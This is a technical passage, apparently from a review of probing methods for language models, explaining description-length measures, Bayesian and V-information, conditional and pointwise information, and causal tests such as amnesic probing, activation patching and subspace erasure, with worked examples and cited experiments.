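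Each sample complexity is the first training size tested that met the target, so the real number for 0.4 bits lies between 100 and 200. No probe reached 0.2 bits, so the last row contains only lower bounds. Whitney and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the result shows that there is not enough data to draw a conclusion.

In the ELMo experiment, the target loss was 0.1 nats (0.14 bits). No layer reached it with 461 labels. When the full set of 474,838 labels was available, layer 1 reached it at 237,967 labels and layer 2 only at the largest training size, while layer 0 never did. Layer 2's total codelength was only 24% longer than layer 1's, but its surplus was 2.6 times as large. Most of the total came from loss below the target, which hid much of the difference in effort.

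The evaluator still has to choose ε. For research, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the original inputs and using its validation loss as ε, so that the target is achievable with any representation at least as good as those inputs. For a practical system, the target should come from the system's requirements. It can also be an accuracy instead of a loss, so someone building a monitor could measure how many labelled texts it takes to reach 95% accuracy.

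When curves cross, the ranking can depend on the choice of target. In the parity example, the noisy label ranks higher with a target of 0.5 bits because it meets that target almost immediately. With a target of 0.1 bits, the original bits rank higher because the noisy label can never meet it. The ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset. Dependence on the target is easier to defend, because a researcher can give reasons for a target, whereas the number of available labels is often an accident.

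Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both measures also depend on the probe's design and training algorithm, and they recommend that benchmarks fix the task, the target and the algorithm together. V-information fixes which predictors a reader may use instead of how much data.

### Bayesian mutual information

Another way to account for limited data is to measure how much a learner can get out of the activations after seeing a given number of labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call this Bayesian mutual information. Their learner starts with a prior over possible rules and updates it with N examples, d_N. It then makes two predictions of the concept, one without the activations and one with them:

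I_θ(H → C | d_N) = Ent_θ(C | d_N) − Ent_θ(C | H, d_N)

Each term is the learner's expected log loss on new texts, so the learner's beliefs are scored against the true distribution. In the 1,000-label example, if the learner starts with the correct belief that the concept is balanced, Bayesian mutual information is 0.4 bits after 100 labels, 0.6 after 200 and 0.7 after 400. These are the lower bounds an ordinary probe would give at each training size.

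Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure can increase with computation, because a model may turn a text into activations that a learner with few examples can use more easily. This avoids the problem that every layer and every random network contains the same information.

Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Suppose a learner has to predict one fair coin toss from another, unrelated one, and initially believes they match with probability 2/3. Its expected loss is 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit for a learner that ignores the other coin, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. This negative value correctly describes a learner misled by the extra information, unlike the negative estimates discussed earlier, which were failed attempts to measure a quantity that can't be negative.

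Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on up to 50 dataset sizes per language, from a single example to a whole collection. With very little English data, the activations of BERT and two related models gave negative information estimates for grammatical relations between words, because the probes overfitted the activations' many coordinates. The simpler fastText vectors gave positive estimates. For parts of speech, they also gave each word a random vector. The probes learned much more slowly from these vectors, but with enough data the results came close to those for fastText, as they should if both identify the word.

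With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information if the learner can represent the true rule, and V-information if it can't. Codelengths can instead grow without limit. Whitney and colleagues describe surplus description length as bounded when the target is the lowest possible loss, but Pimentel and Cotterell show that it also grows without limit if the probe has continuous weights.

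A probe keeps refining its weights as the dataset grows. In standard cases, a probe with k weights trained on n labels has an expected loss about k/(2n) nats above the minimum. This excess shrinks towards zero, but its sum over all n is infinite. Each doubling of the dataset adds about half a bit per weight to the sum, or 1,280 bits for a linear probe on the 2,560 coordinates of a Gemma 3 4B layer. If the target is set slightly above the minimum, the probe's loss eventually reaches it and the sum stops growing.

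Pimentel and Cotterell conclude that their measure is better for probing because it doesn't diverge. But its value at any one point still depends on the number of examples, as a codelength does, so they report whole curves. It also depends on the prior and the type of probe. They approximated the Bayesian learner with an ordinary neural network trained with a penalty on large weights, so the experiments are in effect careful learning curves.

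### Fine-tuning a language model

Researchers have recently applied the online code to the training of language models themselves. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning gives a model a new ability or brings out one it already had. Here the language model takes the place of the probe. It predicts each training label before learning from it, and the researchers add up the losses. They then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the final model:

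EDL = online codelength − n × test loss of the final model

In the 1,000-label example, excess description length (EDL) is the 120 bits it took to learn the rule. Unlike surplus description length, EDL needs no target and no knowledge of the lowest possible loss, so researchers can compute it from ordinary training records and a test set.

Suppose a model's loss on a yes/no task starts at 1 bit per label. If a single example brings it down to 0.1, the total excess over that final loss is 0.9 bits. If the loss stays at 1 bit for 10,000 examples before falling to 0.1, the excess is 9,000 bits. In the first case, the model probably had the ability already, and the example only identified the task.

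A small excess is meaningful only if performance improved a lot, because training on random labels also gives an excess of about zero. Nothing in random labels helps to predict new ones. If the model becomes overconfident during such training, the excess can be negative. Some of the bits may also go into learning the required answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

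The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. When fine-tuning brought out an existing ability, the excess per token fell steadily as the dataset grew. When it taught a new one, the excess per token rose at first. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator, changed the second pattern to the first and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than the patterns alone because the researchers changed what the model knew and the measure changed too.

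*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, finds that a few bits from a single example can often bring out a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to reach comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information. The paper notes that this matters for safety because a model that can already do something dangerous, but hasn't received the right prompt, poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability.

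*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures the effort by the number of trained parameters instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the targeted performance gap.

Donoway and colleagues warn that their measure does not show what a model understands. Fine-tuning can improve predictions through memorisation or superficial patterns, and the measure does not distinguish these gains from gains due to understanding. The result also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between models are fair only if the algorithm stays fixed.

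## Fixing the reader in advance: V-information

The number of bits a probe saves depends partly on how many labelled texts it was trained on. V-information removes this dependence by assuming unlimited data and limiting the reader instead. A researcher chooses which predictors the reader may use, such as all linear probes, and then asks how well the best of them predicts the concept from the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) introduced the measure.

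### The definition

The permitted predictors form the predictive family V. Each predictor f turns an activation vector h into a probability for every value of the concept, written f[h]. It also makes a prediction when it receives no activations, written f[∅]. V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can achieve, without the activations or with them:

Ent_V(C) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](c)

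Ent_V(C | H) = lowest average of −log₂ f[h](c)

V-information is the difference:

I_V(H → C) = Ent_V(C) − Ent_V(C | H)

If predictors in V can come arbitrarily close to some loss without reaching it, that value counts as the lowest.

A linear probe with a bias term can always predict the concept's overall frequencies, so for linear probes Ent_V(C) is the ordinary entropy. V-information is then the entropy minus the best linear probe's log loss. Certified information is calculated the same way, so the result is both a lower bound on the mutual information and an estimate of the V-information for linear probes.

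Xu and colleagues add a condition they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output a set of probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that always outputs those probabilities, whether or not it receives activations. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can be set to zero, leaving only the bias.

Without optional ignorance, unrelated activations could appear to carry negative or positive information. Suppose the only predictor that may use the activations always assigns 90% probability to one answer or the other. If the activations are unrelated to a balanced concept, its log loss is 1.74 bits, and the V-information would be −0.74 bits. The estimate would instead be too high if the predictor without activations had to assign 50% to each answer. For a concept that holds in a tenth of the texts, a probe can learn that frequency through its bias alone and reach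 a loss of 0.469 bits, so unrelated activations would seem to carry 0.531 bits. With optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the activations are independent of the concept.

### From mutual information to R²

If V contains every possible predictor, the best one is the true probability p(c | h), and V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, even the best predictor may fall short of the truth. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the shortfall the V-entropy gap:

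gap = Ent_V(C | H) − Ent(C | H)

This gap is the smallest average KL divergence that any predictor in V can reach. The layers of a language model generally carry equal mutual information, so differences in V-information between layers come from differences in this gap.

R² is another special case. Suppose the concept is a number, and each predictor in V gives a bell curve with a variance of ½ around a linear prediction. The loss in nats is then

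(c − prediction)² + ½ ln π

Without activations, the best prediction is the concept's mean, and the expected squared error is the concept's variance. With activations, the expected squared error is the variance left over after linear regression. The constant cancels in the difference between the two, so the V-information is R² times the concept's variance, or just R² if the concept has a variance of 1.

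If V also lets the reader adjust the width of the bell curve, V-information becomes −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits. The same Gaussian formula gave 1.66 bits for a yes/no concept in the two-cluster example. That figure is not the correct mutual information, but it is the V-information for readers who must predict a yes/no label with a bell curve.

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* states that V-information never exceeds mutual information, but these examples show that this isn't always true. The inequality holds if V includes a predictor that outputs the concept's true overall distribution, because Ent_V(C) then equals Ent(C). Ordinary classification probes meet this condition, but the bell curves above do not. With the fixed-width curve, converting a score from fractions to percentages multiplies the V-information by 10,000 but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

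### How computation creates extractable information

In the earlier exclusive-or example, two coordinates are independently +1 or −1, and the concept holds when they differ. Their mutual information with the concept is 1 bit. A linear probe predicts log-odds of

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

These log-odds average to b over the two corners where the concept holds, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and also over the two where it does not. Log loss is convex, so spreading the log-odds around their average can only raise the expected loss. The probe therefore does best with the same log-odds everywhere, and since the concept is balanced, the best value is zero. The probe then predicts 50% for every text and has a log loss of 1 bit, so the V-information for linear probes is 0 bits.

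Suppose the next layer computes the product h₁h₂. It can do this with two ReLU neurons, which output max(0, h₁ − h₂) and max(0, h₂ − h₁). Their sum is 2 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they are equal, so 1 minus the sum is the product. The product is −1 when the concept holds and +1 when it does not. A linear probe that gives the product a weight of −5 has a log loss of 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is now 1 bit.

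The computation left the mutual information at 1 bit but created 1 bit of extractable information for linear readers. It added none for readers with two ReLU neurons of their own, which could already extract the full bit from the original coordinates. V-information can therefore violate the data processing inequality, and it can differ between layers, or between a trained network and a random one, even when their mutual information is equal.

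Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that a linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty has an accuracy of 0.74. A linear probe reaches 0.99 if the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has. The model seems to store the board in a form that lets a linear probe read the second set of labels but not the first.

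### Encrypted messages and one-way functions

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with encryption. Suppose someone intercepts messages encrypted with RSA and wants to predict a label describing their content. With unlimited computation, the interceptor could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with the label. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing programs, the V-information in the encrypted text is close to zero. Decrypting the text raises it, because the programs can now process the words.

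The arrow in I_V(H → C) matters because V-information, unlike mutual information, can be asymmetric. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product seems to be very hard. Cryptographers assume that there are one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which no fast algorithm can reverse. If they are right and V contains all fast predictors, the input of a one-way function has far more V-information about the output than the output has about the input.

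Finzi and colleagues saw this asymmetry when they trained transformers on Rule 30, a rule for updating a row of black and white cells that mathematicians believe is hard to run backwards. When the models predicted the row after eight updates from the starting row, their loss reached the theoretical minimum. When they predicted the starting row from the later one, their loss stayed above the minimum. A probe predicts the concept from the activations, so the difficulty in that direction is what matters for probing.

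### The estimation guarantee

A researcher has only a sample of N labelled texts. The empirical V-information is the value for that sample, using the predictors in V that fit it best. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, it differs from the true V-information by at most

4 R_N + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the predictors' losses, which measures how well those losses can match random +1s and −1s on N examples. It is large for a flexible family, but for many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second term shrinks at the same rate. B is the largest absolute value allowed for any log-probability a predictor in V can give.

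Mutual information has no such guarantee, as the earlier case of coin-toss labels showed. The family of all predictors can fit any labels perfectly if no activation vector occurs twice, so R_N in this bound never shrinks. Restricting V removes this problem, because estimating V-information only requires estimating the lowest expected loss in a limited family. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives this as the reason V-information is easier to estimate.

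The guarantee can give an upper limit as well as a lower one. For example, with enough data, a researcher could show that linear probes can extract at most 0.1 bits about a concept.

However, the bound is loose at realistic sample sizes. Suppose a researcher caps every probe's confidence at 99.9%, which makes B about 10 bits, and wants 95% certainty. With 10,000 texts, the second term alone is 0.54 bits, more than half of the maximum for a yes/no concept. Reducing it to 0.05 bits would take about 1.2 million texts. The held-out log loss of a trained probe has a much narrower interval, but because that interval describes only one probe, it supports only a lower bound on V-information.

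The theorem also makes assumptions that ordinary probing often breaks. An uncapped logistic probe can give a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite bound B exists. Texts that come in groups are not independent samples. The researcher must also find the predictor in V that fits the sample best. This is feasible for a linear probe because its loss is convex, but training a neural network may not find the best predictor, as Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Data Checklist*.

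A family that includes all linear probes and more must have at least as much V-information as linear probes alone, provided both can output the concept's overall frequencies. If a neural probe from the larger family scores lower than a linear probe, it was poorly trained or has overfitted. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, show how much overfitting can lower V-information. They trained four language models of that period, including BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the held-out V-information of all four had fallen to its lowest level, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

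### Which reader to choose

The main weakness of V-information is that someone has to choose V, and a result for one family may be a poor guide to another. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with methods that aim to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a set of features. These methods train the features so that an adversary, a second neural network, cannot predict the attribute. On three standard datasets, the type of network used in training could recover little about the attribute from the features, but other types could usually recover more. Low V-information for one family is therefore weak evidence that no other family can extract the information.

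**Linear readers** are the most common choice. They are easy to train, and many published results use them. The design of the models also supports this choice, since a network's last layer is usually linear and the earlier layers have to put information in a form it can use. This argument is weaker for middle layers, which pass their activations to non-linear components. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the activations encode a property. A high reading for linear probes then supports the hypothesis of a linear encoding, and a low one counts against it without showing that the information is absent.

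The overseer's actual monitor is a better choice of reader when the question is practical. V-information normally describes the best predictor in a family, which may be much better than the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same family, although one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

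To measure one monitor, a researcher can let V consist of that monitor and every constant prediction, which satisfies optional ignorance. The V-information is then the concept's entropy minus the monitor's log loss, or zero if the difference is negative. The same calculation works for a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. The result applies only to that monitor, and a later version may extract more information.

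*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* recommends measuring how much information the model's next component could extract by using a probe with exactly the same structure as that component. The paper applies this to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that take input from several words at once. It trained a new attention head to predict which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, and converted the head's attention weights into a probability for every possible grammatical tree.

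English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits about their trees on average. From the best layer of each model, all from 2018 and 2019, the probe extracted the following:

| Model | Best layer | Extracted by an attention head | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

A more restricted probe, whose attention scores had to be symmetric between words, extracted at most 23 bits, so an earlier, simpler family would have underestimated what the models' own components could extract. The probe did much worse on an untrained model. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the 31.2 bits come from another neural probe that may have missed some information.

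The trained head shows what a component of this shape could extract, which may differ from what the model's existing heads extract. When the researchers used BERT's own attention weights instead, no head closely matched the grammatical trees. A stricter version of the idea keeps the weights the component already has in the model, as well as its shape. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives the logit lens as a current example of a method that reflects the model's own processing. The logit lens applies the model's output stage to activations from earlier layers, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did in their experiment with nine added concepts.

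V-information measures something different for each of these families, so a value means little unless the researcher names the family. Reporting results for several families also shows whether the ranking of layers depends on the family.

### Information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline probe's score, as in the gain over a control function, can hide information that the activations add. Suppose a label consists of two independent coin tosses, and the baseline reveals the first toss while the activations reveal only the second. Each probe extracts 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the activations contain a bit that the baseline lacks.

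Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the second probe both inputs. Conditional V-information, with B as the baseline, is

I_V(H → C | B) = Ent_V(C | B) − Ent_V(C | B, H)

In the coin example it is 1 bit. The estimate uses two probes, one trained on the baseline joined to the activations and the other on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. It equals the second probe's log loss minus the first's. Because both probes receive the baseline, the estimate is not lower when the activations lack information that the baseline already supplies.

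They used this method with linear probes on ELMo, the 2018 model from the earlier experiments, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table shows how many bits each of ELMo's two later layers adds beyond that baseline.

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
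| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For parts of speech, layer 1's lead fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of the apparent difference between the layers came from information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction. The conditional measure showed that the information already in the word vectors fades, while the information from context lasts much deeper into the network. This addresses the problem that Hewitt and Liang ran into when word identity became harder to read in ELMo's second layer.

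In theory, the conditional figure can never be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. For sentiment in layer 1, it was 0.01 bits lower, so differences of that size are within the method's error.

The baseline can also be a feature of the text. Zhang and colleagues examined a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A small language model could extract 0.649 bits about the label from the full tweets and 0.563 bits from a list of offensive words alone. Once the model had those words, the rest of the tweet added less than 0.1 bits. A probe trained on such labels could score well by detecting the words, so training one to recognise subtler hate speech would require different data.

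Conditional information can also fall because the data has become less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then probed for a quantity that depends on how much the studies' true effects differ. The baseline was the sampling error that each study reported. Adding the activations to a linear probe raised R² by 0.58 on data like the training data, but by only 0.31 on data with larger sampling error. Garg estimates that adding the rest of the input could have raised R² by only 0.62 and 0.33, respectively. The activations supplied about 95% of the possible gain in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the model represented the quantity less well.

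Garg also compared published probes on language models with classifiers that saw only short sequences of letters or words. For four attributes of a chatbot's user, such as age and education, the text classifiers reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98 and the probes 0.94 to 0.98. The users were role-played, and their messages were written to reveal the attribute, so the probes' high scores are no evidence that the model inferred it. Probes for whether a statement is true transferred better to a new topic than the text classifier did. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier was at chance, with 0.49.

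Because these comparisons subtract one score from another, they can still miss what the activations contribute. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe for black and white discs scored 0.74, below the 0.80 of a baseline given only who had placed each disc. A probe given both the activations and that information might still outperform the baseline.

### Bits for a single text

V-information is an average, but someone reviewing a dataset or a monitor may want to know which texts are hard to read. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information for one text with activations h and label c:

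PVI(h → c) = log₂ g′[h](c) − log₂ g[∅](c)

Here g′ is the best predictor in V with the activations, and g is the best one without them. Averaging the pointwise values over all texts gives the V-information. For a balanced concept, a probe that assigns the correct label 90% probability gains 0.85 bits on that text, and one that assigns it 10% loses 2.32 bits. Pointwise values can therefore be negative, even though V-information cannot. They can also be large for rare concepts. If a concept holds in one text in a hundred and a probe raises its probability to 50% in a text where it holds, the gain is 5.64 bits, although the average over all texts cannot exceed 0.081 bits.

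Ethayarajh and colleagues computed these values for language models fine-tuned on text, so their readers took words as input instead of activations. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, some with the lowest values were mislabelled. "Cynthia chewed", labelled ungrammatical, scored −3.51 bits. Values for the same sentence varied between models. Correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65 on this dataset, compared with more than 0.80 on a larger one about whether one sentence follows from another. A single low value may therefore reflect the model as much as the text.

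Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used pointwise values to compare machine and human readers of the same texts. They tested whether product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, had become more informative for AI agents since the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5-mini labelled each listing "select" or "pass", and they balanced the labels so that the maximum value was 1 bit. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the label with and without the listing's text, using separate models for listings from before and after the release.

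The earlier listings contained 0.645 bits of information that the model could use, and the later ones contained 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. Accounting for price, reviews and other differences reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite the earlier listings added only 0.018 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone does not seem to explain the increase. The data are observational, so they cannot show that ChatGPT's release caused it. The increase also means only that the agent's decisions became easier to predict from the text, not that it selected more products.

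For human readers, the researchers asked people to choose products and estimate how well another person could predict their choice from the listing. By this measure, the information in the later listings changed by −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). The comparison is imperfect because the human figure relies on people's own estimates, while the machine figure comes from held-out predictions.

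## Checking whether the model uses the information a probe finds

Every measure so far describes what an outside reader can learn from the activations, but the model may not use that information. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a text is in French and −1 when it is in English, and the later layers compute the answer entirely from other coordinates. A probe can extract the full bit about the language, but flipping the coordinate would not change the answer. Such cases are probably common, because nearly every layer retains all the information in the text, and most of it is irrelevant to any particular answer. Barez and colleagues add that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

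To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers therefore have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and proposes a test for each.

| Criterion | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the concept | A probe reaches a log loss below a chosen threshold on new texts |
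| Use | The model uses this information to perform its task | The output gets worse when a researcher removes the information and leaves everything else alone |
| Misrepresentation | The activations for a text can encode the wrong value | The output improves when a researcher shifts the activations towards the true value |

The third criterion matters because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would shift the activation towards "noun" and check whether BERT then assigns a higher probability to "grammatical". An ordinary probe score can't show whether the explanation is right, because a probe trained on correct labels would get this word wrong, and its log loss would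 rise just as it would if the activation contained no information about the word's part of speech.

Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode a concept, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention counts as removing information about the concept if it raises the entropy of every plausible probe's prediction, making the prediction less certain. It counts as preserving other information if probes for other properties give almost the same predictions as before, with a KL divergence close to zero. No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. Deciding which probes are plausible stand-ins is still an open problem, although the structure of the later layers gives some guidance, as it does for choosing a reader for V-information.

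### Removing a concept

The best-known test of use is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept at the chosen layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction w from each activation vector h:

   h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

3. Train a new probe on the changed activations. If it still predicts the concept, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than the concept's overall frequency.
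4. Run the rest of the model on the changed activations and measure how much its performance drops. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for this drop.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the formula gives h′ = (1, −1). Then h′·w = 0, so a probe with weights w and no bias predicts a probability of 50%.

Removing one probe's direction is often not enough to stop other linear probes from finding the concept. When the noise in different coordinates is correlated, the best probe's direction usually differs from the line between the two class means. Removing it therefore leaves some distance between the means, which another linear probe can use. Once the means coincide, no linear probe can extract anything, for the same reason as in the exclusive-or example.

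That example also shows the main weakness of linear removal. The class means there already coincide, so the method removes nothing. The next layer can still compute the concept, so the model's behaviour would not change even if it depended entirely on the concept.

Removal can also damage other information. Harding gives the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher removes information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives both verbs the same probability. BERT may have been using the nouns' number, but the removal could also have caused this result by damaging information about which noun is the subject.

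Barez and colleagues warn that the model may use the information even if removing it changes nothing, because the model may have a second copy or another route to the same answer. For instance, a later layer may be able to get the concept from another token's activations through attention. Removing the concept at several positions at once makes this explanation less likely, but increases the risk of damaging something else.

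### Changing a concept's value

A researcher can also replace a concept's value instead of removing it, and check whether the output changes to match. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a text that has the concept and records the part of the activation vector that lies along the probe's direction. They then run the model on a text without the concept, replacing the same part of its activation vector with the recorded one. If the output shifts towards the concept, the model responds to that part of the vector.

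Steering is a simpler version that adds a fixed vector to the activations, such as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Barez and colleagues count a consistent effect as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the model works. The added vector may change several features at once, or act through a different mechanism from the one the researcher had in mind. A vector that works on one task may fail on another.

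With more flexible interventions, the mapping between the model and a causal explanation can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the model, as can happen with large probes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to a chosen causal explanation.

Researchers can express the effect of an intervention in bits. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin to decide whether to set the activation to "singular" or "plural", and the model's next verb matches the setting 90% of the time in both cases. The verb then carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin toss. Because the coin toss is independent of the text, this information can only have come through the intervention.

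### The information inside a subspace

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Svete and colleagues extend this idea to define how much information about a concept lies within a subspace, a chosen set of directions in the activations. They split each activation vector into the part inside the subspace, H∥, and the remainder, H⊥. The concept C is a property of the next word the model produces, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. The measure uses the model's output probabilities, so it does not need a probe.

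Looking for a subspace whose removal leaves no information about the concept fails when the concept is correlated with something else. In the paper's example, the only verbs are "goes", with probability 0.7, and "walk", with probability 0.3. One axis encodes number and the other encodes which verb it is. Removing the number axis still leaves 0.88 bits of information about number in the other axis. This is the full entropy of number, because "go" is always singular here and "walk" is always plural. Reducing the information to zero would also require deleting the verb's identity.

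Guerner and colleagues avoid this by taking H∥ from one context and H⊥ from another, chosen independently, and computing the model's output for the combination. This breaks the correlation, so "walks" and "go" become possible too. With mutual information I_q calculated over these artificial combinations, an ideal subspace meets four conditions:

- **Erasure:** the remainder carries no information about the concept, so I_q(C; H⊥) is zero.
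- **Encapsulation:** the subspace carries all of it, so I_q(C; H∥) equals I_q(C; H).
- **Stability:** for a given value of the concept, the remainder tells us as much about the next word X as the whole vector does, so I_q(X; H⊥ | C) equals I_q(X; H | C).
- **Containment:** for a given value of the concept, the subspace tells us nothing more about the next word, so I_q(X; H∥ | C) is zero.

Finding the subspace that best meets these conditions would take too much computation, so the researchers used LEACE, a 2023 method for linear erasure, and checked how well the result met the conditions. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, LEACE found a single direction that held about half of the information about verb number. Removing this direction left other information almost intact, but the direction also carried some information unrelated to number. The researchers could not tell whether the other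 half was encoded nonlinearly or whether correlated features had distorted LEACE's result.

Half of the information was enough to control the output. Replacing this part of the activation with values from plural contexts made the model prefer the plural verb in about 90% of contexts. Removing this part without replacing it strongly biased the model against plural verbs. So deleting a concept does not necessarily leave a model neutral between the answers, because the missing value may affect later computation in the same way as a value for one of the answers.

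The method failed for grammatical gender in a smaller French GPT-2. LEACE removed only about 30% of the information, and setting the gender to masculine or feminine did not control the output. The researchers attribute this to the French model's size and limited training data.

### Information the model cannot yet express

At the last layer, researchers can check use directly because only one step remains. The model's readout, also called the unembedding matrix, holds one vector w for each token, and the token's score, or logit, is h·w. When a model has to choose between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the choice depends only on the sign of

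h · (w_are − w_is)

A probe can learn whatever direction best separates singular from plural subjects. The model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on h's component along the difference between their readout vectors, which may point in a different direction. Suppose h is (1, 0.2) for plural subjects and (−1, 0.2) for singular ones, and the "are" vector minus the "is" vector is (0, 1). A probe can separate the two perfectly using the first coordinate, but the model always chooses "are" because the second coordinate is positive in both cases.

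He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found such a gap early in the training of Pythia-6.9B. On 320 prompts like the one above, a probe identified the subject's number with 93% accuracy after 512 training steps. The model itself chose the correct verb 50% of the time, which is chance level. By step 2,000 of 143,000, both scored 100%. The probe had scored 60% before training, so most of its accuracy at step 512 came from something the model had learned.

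A score of 50% doesn't prove that grammatical number had no effect on the model's output. If the difference between the readout vectors in the example were (0.1, 1), the result would be 0.3 for plural subjects and 0.1 for singular ones. The model would always choose "are", but by a larger margin for plural subjects.

To test what causes the delay, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. They compared probe and model on a related task, predicting how common the next token is. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 when the readout learned at normal or fourfold speed, and by step 2,048 at quarter speed. The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

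Some gaps between probe and model accuracy in Pythia-6.9B lasted until the end of training. After openings such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe always identified the correct verb form, but the model chose it only 75% of the time. When asked which of two numbers is greater, the model was right 63% of the time, while the probe scored 100%. But this second gap is weak evidence that the model encodes the comparison. A probe on the untrained model scored 86%, probably because it could learn a value for each number.

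The researchers also looked for the directions the readout uses to express subject number. They applied a reconstruction of Pythia-1B's final readout to activations from step 1,000, and it chose the right verb 90.0% of the time. Removing eight of its learned directions lowered accuracy to 48.7%, while removing similar random directions gave 93.1%. Keeping only the eight directions gave 93.8%. This is good causal evidence about the last step of the computation, but it does not show how the earlier layers worked out the subject's number.

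### What reaches the logits

Information can also reach the logits without affecting the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models images of simple coloured shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to predict details of the image from the activations or from the highest logits. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the object asked about was in the image.

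| Input to the probe | Accuracy on the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the best layer | 85% | 0.60 |
| Top two logits ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 1.78 |
| As many top logits as the model has layers | 84% | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 85% | 0.84 |
| Baseline | 12% | 2.00 |

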